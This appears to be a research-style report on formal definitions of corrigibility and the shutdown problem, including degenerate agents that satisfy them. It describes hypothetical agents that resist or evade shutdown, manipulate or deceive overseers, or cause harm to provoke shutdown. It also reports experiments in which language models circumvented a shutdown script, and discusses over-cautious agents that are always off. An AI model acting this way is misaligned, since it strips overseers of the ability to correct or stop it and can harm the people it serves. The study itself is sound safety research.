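# Agents that meet formal definitions of corrigibility without being safe or useful

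## What the formal definitions of corrigibility require

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts, and preferably helps with, human correction, including shutdown. Researchers are interested in corrigibility because developers may give a system the wrong goal or train it badly, and will then want to stop it and repair it. This is easy with an ordinary program, but it might not be with a system capable enough to notice the repair coming and work against it. Since 2015, researchers have tried to define corrigibility mathematically so that they could prove that a particular design has it.

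An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its overseer is the person or group entitled to correct it or shut it down. Several formal definitions of corrigibility allow degenerate agents, which meet the letter of the definition but are useless, unsafe or outside real human control. An agent that never does anything can satisfy some of these definitions, and so can one that obeys every shutdown request but prevents its overseer from making one.

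### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Most of the formal work concerns agents that maximise expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. For almost any goal, even one that doesn't mention survival, staying on scores higher than going off, because an agent that is off can do nothing more for its goal. The same reasoning applies to changes to the goal. Arbital's *Corrigibility*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that collects stamps. If its programmers altered it to prefer bottle caps, the future would contain fewer stamps, so the agent gives that future a lower score under its current goal.

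*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the notion, considers an agent that maximises one utility function and learns that its programmers meant to install another. Learning this does not make the agent accept correction, because it still ranks outcomes by the function it has, and correction would lead to outcomes it ranks lower. It therefore has a reason to hide the mismatch or to talk its programmers out of fixing it.

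In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes how far this argument reaches. He points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences. Even if staying on would serve one goal, this does not show that it would serve all of them on balance. Thorstad is also unconvinced by the experimental evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) got around the script and kept solving problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared, so unclear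 instructions probably explain at least part of the effect.

These objections weaken the claim that resistance is nearly universal. They weaken the case for corrigibility less, because a builder who cannot be sure which goals a system has ended up with cannot be sure that those goals are harmless.

### The informal definition

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four requirements. The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least to report that they are broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

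Arbital's main specification of corrigibility requires an agent to tolerate correction, but not to assist with it. The agent must have no preference for interfering with correction, and its other goals must give it no incentive to interfere. A stronger version requires the agent to help, for example by rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button. Arbital leaves this version optional because people might not want an AI to take an active part in their attempts to shut it down.

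Both texts reject the obvious approach of leaving the agent's goal as it is and adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. If an agent gains from misleading its programmers but is penalized for whatever its utility function classifies as deception, it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues regard the search itself as the fault, even if it never finds anything. They want a system with no incentive to resist correction, so their formal requirements concern what a utility function rewards.

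### The three-step model and the five desiderata

The formal model is deliberately simple and has three steps. First, the agent takes an action. Next, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent acts again, with shutting down as one of its options. Soares and colleagues stress that they do not expect real systems to have literal buttons. The button represents correction in general because shutdown is the bluntest kind.

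The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal one, written U_N, is their first attempt at specifying what they want, and they do not fully trust it. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down. Their task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
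3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does. It fails because the agent can influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent's expected value is then 6. If distracting the programmers lowers the value of normal operation to 9 and the chance of a press to one tenth, its expected value rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it distracts them. Raising the reward for shutdown removes this incentive, but raising it too far gives the agent a reason to cause a press.

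Soares and colleagues tried more careful combinations but found none that met all five desiderata, and they noticed that two of the five are in tension. An agent that must keep its successors obedient and otherwise maximise U_N needs a rule for how much U_N to give up for obedience. If the rule is "as much as it takes", the agent could use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it would still shut down if asked. A decade later, Nayebi (2025) proved in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward function can secure all five for an agent that simply maximises its total reward. The proof covers a class of environments in which the agent can switch itself off, tamper with its own reward, and reach states that people consider catastrophic but the reward function scores as positive. Nayebi instead proposes keeping several utilities separate and ranking them,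 with safety above the task.

Later authors often use a shorter list. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose version Thorstad quotes, describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing the press, because an agent whose actions are about to lead to a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

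### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The desiderata describe the agent's utility function but not the human's. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds the human's interests to the model. Its example is a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The conversation leaves some people better off and others worse off. The chatbot can escape control by steering the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or by ignoring a request to stop and opening a new chat window.

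The model gives the agent two decisions, one before the human's request and one after it. The request is H, where H=0 means that the human asks for shutdown. S follows the second decision, and S=0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down. Carey and Everitt keep S separate from the agent's decision to obey because an agent may decide to shut down and still fail to achieve S=0 if it has already built subagents that ignore commands. U, the human's utility, comes last, with 0 as the neutral level. A policy, π, is the rule that determines what the agent does in every situation.

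The definitions also need the operator do(), which distinguishes making something happen from observing it. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality*, explain it with a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to become green if the sprinkler is on, and has a 30% chance of becoming green if it is off. Someone who sees green grass can infer that the sprinkler was probably on, because the probability rises from 30% to about 59%. Someone who paints the grass green learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 30%. Painting is an intervention, which sets the grass to green and cuts the link to whatever would normally have decided its colour. The observer's probability is written P(sprinkler on | green), and the painter's is written P(sprinkler on | do(green)).

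Obedience is the condition

P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1.

This means that if a shutdown request were made to occur, regardless of what would otherwise have caused or prevented it, the agent and its subagents would certainly shut down. The do() matters for agents that nobody ever asks to stop, because the ordinary conditional probability of shutdown given a request is undefined when there are no requests. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form, which requires only that the agent never ignore a request that actually arises.

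Obedience is worth little if the human fails to ask when asking is needed. Vigilance is the condition

E[U | what the human sees] < E[U with S=0 imposed | what the human sees] implies H=0.

Here E is the expected, or average, value, and "U with S=0 imposed" is the utility the human would get if the agent were off, whatever it would otherwise have done. So the human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue is expected to be worse than stopping it. They may also ask more often, so someone who knows nothing about the agent can be vigilant by always asking, and better information lets them ask less. Although this condition describes the human, the agent's policy must ensure, with probability 1, that it is met. A chatbot that lulls its user into staying fails this requirement, even if it would have shut down promptly when asked.

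That leaves a loophole. An agent could make itself indispensable, so that switching it off would be a disaster and even a vigilant human would have no reason to ask. Caution closes it:

E[U with S=0 imposed] ≥ 0.

Shutting the agent down must not leave the human below the neutral level on average.

Carey and Everitt's formal variant of corrigibility is shutdown instructability, which a policy has if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. They call a policy beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0, and prove that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial. This is a weak requirement, since a policy with an expected utility of exactly zero for the human meets it. They also formalise non-obstruction, which requires that having the agent on would have been no worse for the human than having it off, whatever the human had wanted.

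These requirements are relative to a particular overseer. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, summarises the result as a guarantee that holds if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. Software that meets the definition with an attentive user can therefore fail it with a distracted one.

### A running example

The following example is original to this report. An agent has one task, which is equally likely to be good for the human (worth +1) or harmful (worth −3). If the agent is off, the human gets 0. The agent does the task unless something stops it.

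| Agent and overseer | If the task is good | If the task is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always does the task, whatever anyone asks | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Agent is always off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obedient agent, overseer who never asks | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Obedient agent, informed overseer | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

The informed overseer can tell whether the task is good or harmful and requests shutdown only when it is harmful. The agent and this overseer together meet all three of Carey and Everitt's conditions: the agent shuts down on request, the overseer requests shutdown in the one case where continuing (−3) is worse than stopping (0), and shutdown does not harm the human. Their average of +0.5 is also the highest any agent could achieve here, because the best possible result is +1 when the task is good and 0 when it is harmful.

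If the overseer cannot tell the two kinds of task apart, they expect −1 from letting the agent continue, so vigilance requires them to ask for shutdown every time. The average is then 0, and the human is safe but gets no benefit from the agent. All three conditions still hold.

### Behaviour, incentives and outcomes

The definitions so far test different kinds of things. Obedience tests the agent's behaviour when a request arrives, regardless of the agent's reasons. The five desiderata test its incentives, meaning what it stands to gain. Benefit tests outcomes. An agent can pass one kind of test and fail another, as many of the degenerate agents do.

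Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) introduced the instrumental control incentive in *Agent Incentives*. An agent has this incentive over a feature of the world if it can influence its own utility through that feature. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains the test with a thought experiment that splits the agent's decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through the feature, and the other affects it by every other route. The agent has the incentive if the first copy makes a difference to its utility. The chatbot has such an incentive over the user's request to stop, because its conversation influences whether the user makes the request, and the request influences how long the conversation lasts.

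Removing the incentive to influence the request does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent without that incentive may still mislead the human as a side effect of something else it is doing, or let the shutdown mechanism decay because it has no reason to maintain it. Tests of behaviour catch such failures directly. Carey and Everitt chose them partly because they can be applied without looking inside the agent or assuming that it maximises a utility function. But the original definition requires that the agent not *attempt* to manipulate anyone, and an agent whose attempts fail can still pass a test of behaviour.

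Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent in a one-round game where the assistant may act, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. One policy satisfies every applicable desideratum (those about successors don't apply in a single round) but has negative expected utility for the human. Another has positive expected utility but violates at least one of the shutdown desiderata. The running example also shows that obedience and benefit can diverge. When the overseer never makes a request, the obedient agent averages −1, while an agent that ignores all requests but can recognise a harmful task, and declines to do it, averages +0.5.

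Shutdown instructability secures benefit because it combines obedience, which concerns only behaviour, with vigilance and caution, which are defined in terms of the human's utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that checking vigilance and caution exactly would require knowing what the human really values. A designer who knew that could build an agent to pursue it directly and would have much less need of a shutdown button. They suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans or to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

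### What a degenerate agent shows

For comparison, suppose a customer requires only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this specification but be useless. Programmers may be unlikely to write such a program, but it shows that the specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

A degenerate agent satisfies a formal definition of corrigibility without being safe or useful. Finding one proves that the definition is too weak to capture what people had in mind. The definition may still be useful, since its conditions may all be necessary even though they are not sufficient. Finding such an agent also does not mean that anyone will build it.

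A gap in a definition matters more when an optimiser searches for something that meets the definition. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits met the goal in a way no engineer would have proposed, using the tracks on its circuit board as a radio antenna to pick up oscillations from nearby computers. Carey and Everitt suggest an algorithm that takes any reward function and finds the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. If a degenerate agent meets these conditions and has the highest expected reward, the algorithm will return it.

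## Agents that do nothing or are always off

The simplest degenerate agent is one that is always off. It does no work, whatever its overseer wants, but it can meet every condition of shutdown instructability. An agent that stays on but does nothing can also meet them all.

### How an agent that is always off passes

In Carey and Everitt's model, this agent chooses to shut down at its second decision, regardless of what the human has requested. It has built no subagents, so S=0 with probability 1.

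This agent satisfies obedience trivially. Making the human ask for shutdown changes H, but the agent's behaviour does not depend on H, so S is still certain to be 0.

Nothing ever triggers the vigilance condition. This agent's policy is to be off, so imposing shutdown changes nothing. Whatever the human knows,

E[U | what the human sees] = E[U with S=0 imposed | what the human sees].

Vigilance requires a shutdown request only when the left side is strictly smaller than the right, which never happens. So any human counts as vigilant, even one who is asleep or badly misinformed.

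An agent that is always off can fail only the caution condition. It meets that condition if being off is worth at least the neutral level to the human, and its policy is then also beneficial, because the agent is always off. Carey and Everitt note that cautious agents that always shut down must be beneficial.

In the running example, the agent that is always off averages 0, while the obedient agent with an informed overseer averages +0.5. The gap is the same in Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, where the user is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from the conversation. A chatbot that obeys and does not manipulate keeps talking to the users who gain and stops for the others, so it averages +0.5, while one that is always off averages 0. Both chatbots are shutdown instructable, and the definition does not rank one above the other.

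Carey and Everitt say that an agent has shutdown alignment if it shuts down whenever that is better for the human. They acknowledge that such an agent may be "over-cautious" and shut down too often, just as a vigilant human may ask for shutdown too often. This leniency is reasonable, because a definition that penalised every unnecessary shutdown would count against an agent for stopping in doubtful cases. But the definition sets no limit on unnecessary shutdowns, so an agent that is always off also meets it.

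Replacing "strictly smaller" with "smaller or equal" in the vigilance condition would not help much. The human would then have to request shutdown from an agent that is already off, and the agent would still meet the definition with any overseer who always requests shutdown.

### A condition against indiscriminate shutdown

Carey and Everitt state a condition that excludes an agent that is always off, but as a premise of one theorem, not as part of their definition. The theorem says when a shutdown-aligned agent must also be weakly shutdown instructable, meaning that it has to obey only the requests that actually arise. The condition, "no indiscriminate shutdown" or P(S=0) ≠ 1, is one of the theorem's four premises. It is needed because the proof uses a situation in which the agent stays on, and an agent that is always off has none.

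An agent that is always off is not a counterexample to the theorem, because if it is cautious, it already has the property in the conclusion. But it follows no instructions, so it contradicts the plain-language version of the theorem, in which the agent acquires that property by letting the human give an accurate instruction and then following it.

Adding this premise to the definition of shutdown instructability would not rule out an agent that works on one task in a thousand, chosen by serial number, and shuts down for the rest. With an informed overseer, that agent would average 0.0005 in the running example. An agent that stays on, does nothing, and shuts down if anyone asks could also meet the definition. The human gets 0 from it whether it is on or off, so the vigilance condition never applies.

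The premise would also exclude an agent that has done nothing wrong. In the running example, the uninformed overseer has to request shutdown every time, so an obedient agent is off with probability 1 and fails the new condition.

A better condition would be P(S=0 | do(H=1)) < 1, meaning that the agent would not be certain to shut down if the human let it continue. This distinguishes an agent that shuts down whatever its overseer does from one that shuts down because a nervous overseer tells it to. But the idle agent still passes, and no condition on S alone could exclude it, because S indicates only whether the agent is on, not whether it does anything worthwhile.

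Other definitions have the same gap. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), an agent counts as not resisting shutdown if it reaches a shutdown state, so an agent that goes there immediately and stays there qualifies. The paper describes shutdown instructability as stronger because it excludes agents that resist for a while and shut down later, but that added requirement doesn't exclude an agent that shuts down immediately.

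### Non-obstruction

Non-obstruction might seem harder for a useless agent to meet, because it concerns what the human can achieve. Carey and Everitt take the idea from Alexander Turner, who suggested it as an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. Their formal version considers a range of utility functions that the human might have had, along with the ways the human's behaviour would have changed to match. For each of them, the agent must satisfy

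E[U] ≥ E[U with S=0 imposed].

For an agent that is always off, the two sides of the inequality are equal under every utility function, because the agent is off whatever the human wants. It passes because the inequality is not strict, which is why Carey and Everitt call the condition "weakly outperforming shutdown". A strict inequality would also contradict one of their theorems. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. An agent that is always off is obedient and ensures vigilance, so it must be non-obstructive.

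An agent that is always off doesn't get in the way of any project its owner might take on, so it does better on this test than many useful agents. For example, an agent that speeds up almost every project but gets in the way of one is obstructive with respect to that one.

Requiring the human to be strictly better off for every goal would exclude the inactive agent, but also much else. A pocket calculator would fail if the goals included growing tomatoes, because it neither helps nor hinders that. A more moderate rule would require an improvement for at least one goal and no loss for any other. This rule already requires some usefulness, though an agent could meet it by doing a single trivial favour.

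### An agent with nothing to gain

The five desiderata in Soares and colleagues concern incentives, and an agent with a constant utility function is the natural degenerate case. If it assigns a utility of 5 to every outcome, every action has an expected utility of 5. The agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button, so it meets the two desiderata that forbid incentives to do either.

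An agent that values all outcomes equally gains nothing from shutting down when someone presses the button, so it fails the desideratum that requires an incentive to do so. It can also do harm without any incentive to, because all its actions tie for best and maximising expected utility does not determine whether it sits still or floods the building.

A small change makes the agent obey the shutdown button. Its utility is now 0 if someone presses the button and the agent or one of its subagents stays on, and 1 otherwise. As long as the agent can reliably shut down, it can get 1 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a press. If someone does press the button, the agent has a reason to shut down. Building a disobedient subagent could only lower its score. This function meets four of the five desiderata. It fails only the fifth, on maximising U_N, the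 utility function for the agent's normal task. Because the function doesn't include U_N, it gives the agent no reason to do any work.

The informal definition has no requirement of this kind, but a completely inert agent still fails it because it neither repairs nor reports broken safety measures. The definition therefore requires some activity, although only in support of correction. Carey and Everitt's formal version does not require this activity, because they treat the repair requirement as covered by the condition that a request must lead to shutdown. An agent that is always off meets that condition even if its shutdown button is broken.

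### Silence and stillness

Definitions of honesty and harmlessness can have similar gaps. Nayebi proposes several separate utilities, including one for truthfulness that gives the assistant +1 if every sentence it utters is true and −1 otherwise. The assistant may send an empty message, which scores +1 because it contains no false sentences. A message that says only that it will either rain tomorrow or not also scores +1.

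An assistant that speaks, by contrast, risks saying something false. Suppose each sentence it says has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that 50 sentences are all true is about 60.5%, so if the score is +1 when all are true and −1 otherwise, the expected score is 0.605 − 0.395 = 0.21. An assistant trained on this score alone would do best to stay silent. Nayebi's full scheme excludes an assistant that is always off, since its highest-ranked utility gives −1 to an assistant that switches itself off. However, an assistant that waits silently for permission to act avoids both penalties.

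For non-manipulation, staying still is the physical counterpart to staying silent. If a delivery robot stands in a corridor and never moves, people may have to walk around it, but it is hard to accuse it of steering them, since they would face the same obstacle if the robot had no software. This defence depends on using a robot without software as the baseline. Compared with a corridor with no robot, people are worse off.

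Penalties for having a large effect on the world explicitly compare actions with doing nothing. Nayebi's version takes a set of side goals, such as keeping the off switch working, and averages how much an action changes the assistant's expectation of achieving each one. Nayebi also defines an imaginary act of inaction that leaves the world exactly as it was, so its penalty is by definition zero, the lowest any action can receive.

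Whether the penalty makes an agent inactive depends on the penalty's weight. For a task worth 0.5 with an impact of 0.2, the net score is 0.5 minus the weight times 0.2. A weight of 2 gives a score of 0.1, so the agent does the task, but a weight of 3 gives −0.1, so it does nothing. Carey and Everitt suggest using such a penalty to approximate caution. A designer who does so but is unsure of the right weight will be tempted to set it high, and a high enough weight produces an agent that never acts.

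### Whether inactive agents are safe

An agent that does nothing is often safe if nobody has come to rely on it. But the formal definitions also cover agents that stop after people have begun to depend on them, and these may not be safe.

Carey and Everitt give the example of a system in charge of an electricity network, where simply switching it off may be dangerous. They say that shutdown should ideally end the agent's influence on the world and return control to the user responsibly. Their model can represent an agent that fails to do this because it takes over the network at its first decision and shuts down at its second, whatever anyone says. This agent satisfies obedience and vigilance for the same reasons as before. Only caution can exclude it, because the human's utility with the agent off now includes the effects of the blackout that shutdown causes.

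Thorstad states the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. A designer could then leave out those in which a sudden stop would be dangerous. This target is more sensible, but it does not exclude an agent that is always off, since that agent is also off in the circumstances the designer lists.

Caution is also a condition on average utility. Suppose a hospital replaces its night rounds with a monitoring system that turns out to be always off. On 99 nights in 100 nobody needs help, and an undisturbed night is worth +1 to the patients. On the remaining night the system misses an emergency, which is worth −50. The average is 0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49, so the monitor is cautious, shutdown instructable and beneficial by Carey and Everitt's definitions, even though it will eventually let someone die. They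 say that a utility function can incorporate aversion to risk, so a designer could count the emergency as much worse than −50. The safety of the inactive agent would then depend on the designer choosing the right number.

Low-impact penalties can hide the same problem. In Nayebi's hypothetical case of inaction, the world stays unchanged, but a patient's condition can worsen while a monitor does nothing. A penalty that uses an unchanged world as its baseline does not count harm that the agent could have prevented.

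An agent can also do harm by staying silent. Suppose the agent in the running example knows whether its task is good or harmful, but the overseer does not. If the agent says nothing and goes ahead unless stopped, the average is 0 with a vigilant overseer and −1 with an overconfident one who never asks. In either case, one true sentence from the agent would raise the average to +0.5 if the overseer believed it and acted on it. The truthfulness score is +1 whether or not the agent speaks.

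The vigilance condition rules out the harmful case because the agent's policy must ensure that the overseer is vigilant, and an overseer who never asks is not vigilant here. Nayebi's scheme does not rule it out in the same way, because Nayebi assumes the overseer is vigilant when proving that the scheme benefits the human, and does not require the assistant to supply the information that would make them vigilant.

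### The case for leaving usefulness out

One defense of the definitions is that corrigibility is supposed to guarantee only that an agent does not make things worse, not that it is good at its job. On this view, an agent that is off is the natural baseline for that guarantee.

*Simplifying Corrigibility* recommends cutting the concept of corrigibility down to a bare minimum and trying to solve that. It responds to Max Harms, who argues that corrigibility should be the only objective people try to give a potentially superintelligent AI, and who catalogues the many properties it would include. A definition this narrow does not have to exclude useless agents, because it is not meant to describe everything people want from an AI. Useless agents are a more serious problem for Harms's proposal, since an agent with no other objective would have to get its reasons for working from corrigibility itself.

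*Corrigibility Transformation* also treats accepting updates and performing well as separate requirements. It presents a method for constructing goals that let an agent accept updates without hurting its performance. In tests with simple navigation puzzles and language models that write code, the systems accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and they still performed well when no update came. An agent that is always off would have met the first requirement but failed the second.

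Inactive agents can be useful to a designer. Carey and Everitt's algorithm searches among shutdown-instructable policies for the one with the highest reward, so it works only if at least one such policy exists. The policy of always being off qualifies whenever the agent is able to shut down and being off is worth at least 0. The algorithm can still return a better policy. In the running example, with an informed overseer and a reward equal to the human's utility, it would return the obedient policy, worth +0.5, rather than the inactive one, worth 0. If no active policy qualified, the inactive one would be a sensible fallback.

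Trying to exclude inactive agents within the existing conditions can also exclude good ones. Carey and Everitt note that the zero of the utility scale can represent whatever level someone requires, so a designer might set it at the level an existing tool already provides. If that level is 0.3 in the running example, being off is worth −0.3, and the agent that is always off fails caution. The obedient agent with an informed overseer now averages +0.2, so it is still beneficial, but it fails caution too, because caution depends on what happens when the agent is off.

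The argument for separate requirements is therefore strong, as long as nobody treats meeting the safety conditions alone as progress. An inactive agent meets them because it loses nothing by being shut down. An agent that does valuable work usually would lose something, so the inactive agent's success is no evidence that a working agent can meet the same conditions.

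## Agents that seek their own shutdown

A designer might reward an agent for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button, to make up for what the agent loses by being switched off. If the reward is too large, the agent will try to get the button pressed. It will obey every request to stop and never interfere with one, so it passes any test that checks only for those two behaviors. The third desideratum of Soares and colleagues excludes such an agent by ruling out any incentive to cause a press. Some researchers dispute this ban because they think an agent that wants to be shut down could be safer than one that doesn't.

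### Setting the reward for shutdown

In the simplest utility function that Soares and colleagues consider, pressing the shutdown button replaces U_N, the score for the normal task, with one constant if the agent shuts down and a lower one if it stays on. Any such pair of constants will make the agent obey the button, but the size of the higher one, the shutdown reward, also determines whether the agent wants the button pressed.

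In the earlier numerical example, distracting the programmers lowered the value of normal operation from 10 to 9 and the chance of a button press from one half to one tenth. Suppose the agent can also provoke a press, which again lowers the value of normal operation to 9 but raises the chance of a press to nine tenths. The agent's expected utility then depends on the shutdown reward as follows.

| Shutdown reward | Work normally | Distract the programmers | Provoke a press |
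|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Soares and colleagues prove that both failures are general. Their Theorem 1 concerns an action that costs the agent something under U_N but makes a press less likely. There is always a threshold such that, if the shutdown reward is below it, the agent prefers this action to its default. In the example, the threshold is

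9 − (1 × 0.5 / 0.4) = 7.75,

where 9 is the value of normal operation after the distraction, 1 is the cost of distracting, 0.5 is the default chance of no press, and 0.4 is the amount by which distracting raises that chance. Theorem 2 is the mirror image. If an action costs something but makes a press more likely, the agent prefers it whenever the shutdown reward is above some threshold, which is 10.25 here.

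The agent leaves the button alone when the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. This range shrinks as manipulation reduces the agent's payoff by less. If distracting and provoking each reduce it by 0.1 instead of 1, the range is only 9.775 to 10.025. If they reduce it by almost nothing, the designer has to set the reward almost exactly equal to 10, the payoff the agent could get from normal operation. That payoff is hard to know in advance, and it changes while the agent is running. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown might win the lottery and then have a reason to prevent shutdown, or suffer a loss and have a reason to cause it.

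They also warn that the actions in their theorems are not always manipulative. An agent might spend extra effort making sure that a new subagent is corrigible, which might reassure the programmers and make a press less likely without manipulating anyone. Similarly, an agent can make a press more likely without manipulation by spending time reporting a fault in its own software.

### Doing harm in order to be switched off

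An agent that wants to be shut down and can reach its own shutdown button will press it, which makes the agent useless but may do no other damage. An agent that cannot reach the button is dangerous because it can behave badly to make people press it. Soares and colleagues warn that with a large enough shutdown reward, an agent might intentionally harm people to get them to shut it down.

Suppose the shutdown reward is 20 and the agent can set fire to the building. The fire would be worth −50 under U_N, and it would make a press 99.9% likely. The agent's expected utility is

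0.001 × (−50) + 0.999 × 20 = 19.93.

This is more than the 18.9 the agent gets from the milder provocation in the table. The people in the building suffer the damage whether or not anyone presses the button, but the agent's utility includes U_N only if nobody does, so the damage barely affects its calculation. The agent can therefore prefer a more destructive act if that act makes a press even slightly more certain.

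The risk of being switched off, which usually gives an agent such as a staple maker a reason not to threaten people, also fails as a deterrent here. If an agent wants to be off, people who switch it off to protect themselves are also giving in to it.

Shutdown instructability excludes some but not all of these agents. If the harm outweighs everything useful the agent has done, the human is below the neutral level even after shutdown, and the agent fails the caution condition. But suppose an agent does work worth +2 to the human, then causes damage worth −1 and is about to cause more. The human asks it to stop, and it stops. The agent is obedient, the human is vigilant, and the human ends up at +1, so the agent is also cautious. Carey and Everitt count a shutdown problem as solved if the human's expected utility is not negative, so this agent solves it, even though the human would have had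 +2 if the agent had stopped after the useful work.

### Utility indifference

If the right shutdown reward depends on what normal operation is worth, the designer could have the agent's utility function adjust the reward automatically. This is the idea behind utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues adapt from a proposal by Stuart Armstrong. The agent still gets U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets the shutdown utility U_S plus a correction, f, which depends on the agent's first action, a:

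f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. For any given first action, the agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button.

In the example with a shutdown reward of 2, f is 10 − 2 = 8 if the agent works normally, so its expected utility is 10 whether or not somebody presses the button. If it distracts the programmers, f is 9 − 2 = 7, and its expected utility is 9 either way. Distracting or provoking them therefore only loses the agent one unit of utility. Once somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down as it should, because f depends only on its first action and cannot affect its choice of the second.

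This removes the incentives in Theorems 1 and 2, but it has a side effect. The agent chooses its first action by looking only at E[U_N | no press, a], so it behaves as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues show what can go wrong with a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 to the agent under U_N and tails is worth 0. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected utility is

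0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

The arm ensures that the agent is switched off whenever the coin lands tails, and the correction then gives the agent the same utility as if the coin had landed heads. The coin still lands tails half the time. The same arrangement makes reckless gambles attractive. Suppose the agent can choose between a safe job worth 10 and a lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning a million. The ticket is worth 0.1 on average. But if the agent first arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the ticket loses, its expected utility from the ticket is a million, so it turns down the job.

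An agent that cannot build such an arm may commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people press the button. If people tend to press the button after events that score highly under U_N, the agent also has a reason to change those people so that they don't press it. The correction was meant to stop the agent from causing or preventing a press, but in these cases it gives the agent new reasons to do both.

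Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but leave the details to later work. In the notation used for obedience, the agent would evaluate E[U_N | do(no press), a] instead of E[U_N | no press, a]. Intervening on the button gives the agent no evidence about the coin, so the probability of heads stays at one half. The arm is then worth 5, the same as watching, and the agent would not build it if that meant losing even a little utility. Even with this change, an indifferent agent would not give up any utility to ensure that the agents it builds obey shutdown commands.

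### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a similar result for a wider class of agents. The agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, which makes one less likely, or try to cause a press, which makes one more likely. The theorem makes six assumptions:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
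2. It thinks at least one step ahead and uses its predictions to evaluate its actions.
3. It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
4. Shifting probability between outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
5. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

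Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome where somebody presses it will reliably try to cause a press. This follows because the agent doesn't mind manipulating the button, so its three options differ only in how likely a press is, and it chooses the one that gives the best chance of the outcome it prefers. Even a slight preference is enough, since the agent gives up nothing by manipulating the button.

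An agent could escape the theorem by having no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that this is hard for a useful agent. It also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that whenever the agent has no preference between two options, it is exactly indifferent, and any improvement to one would make it prefer that one. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long run, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can be indifferent in at most 6, because it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length to the other and so has a reason to manipulate the button.

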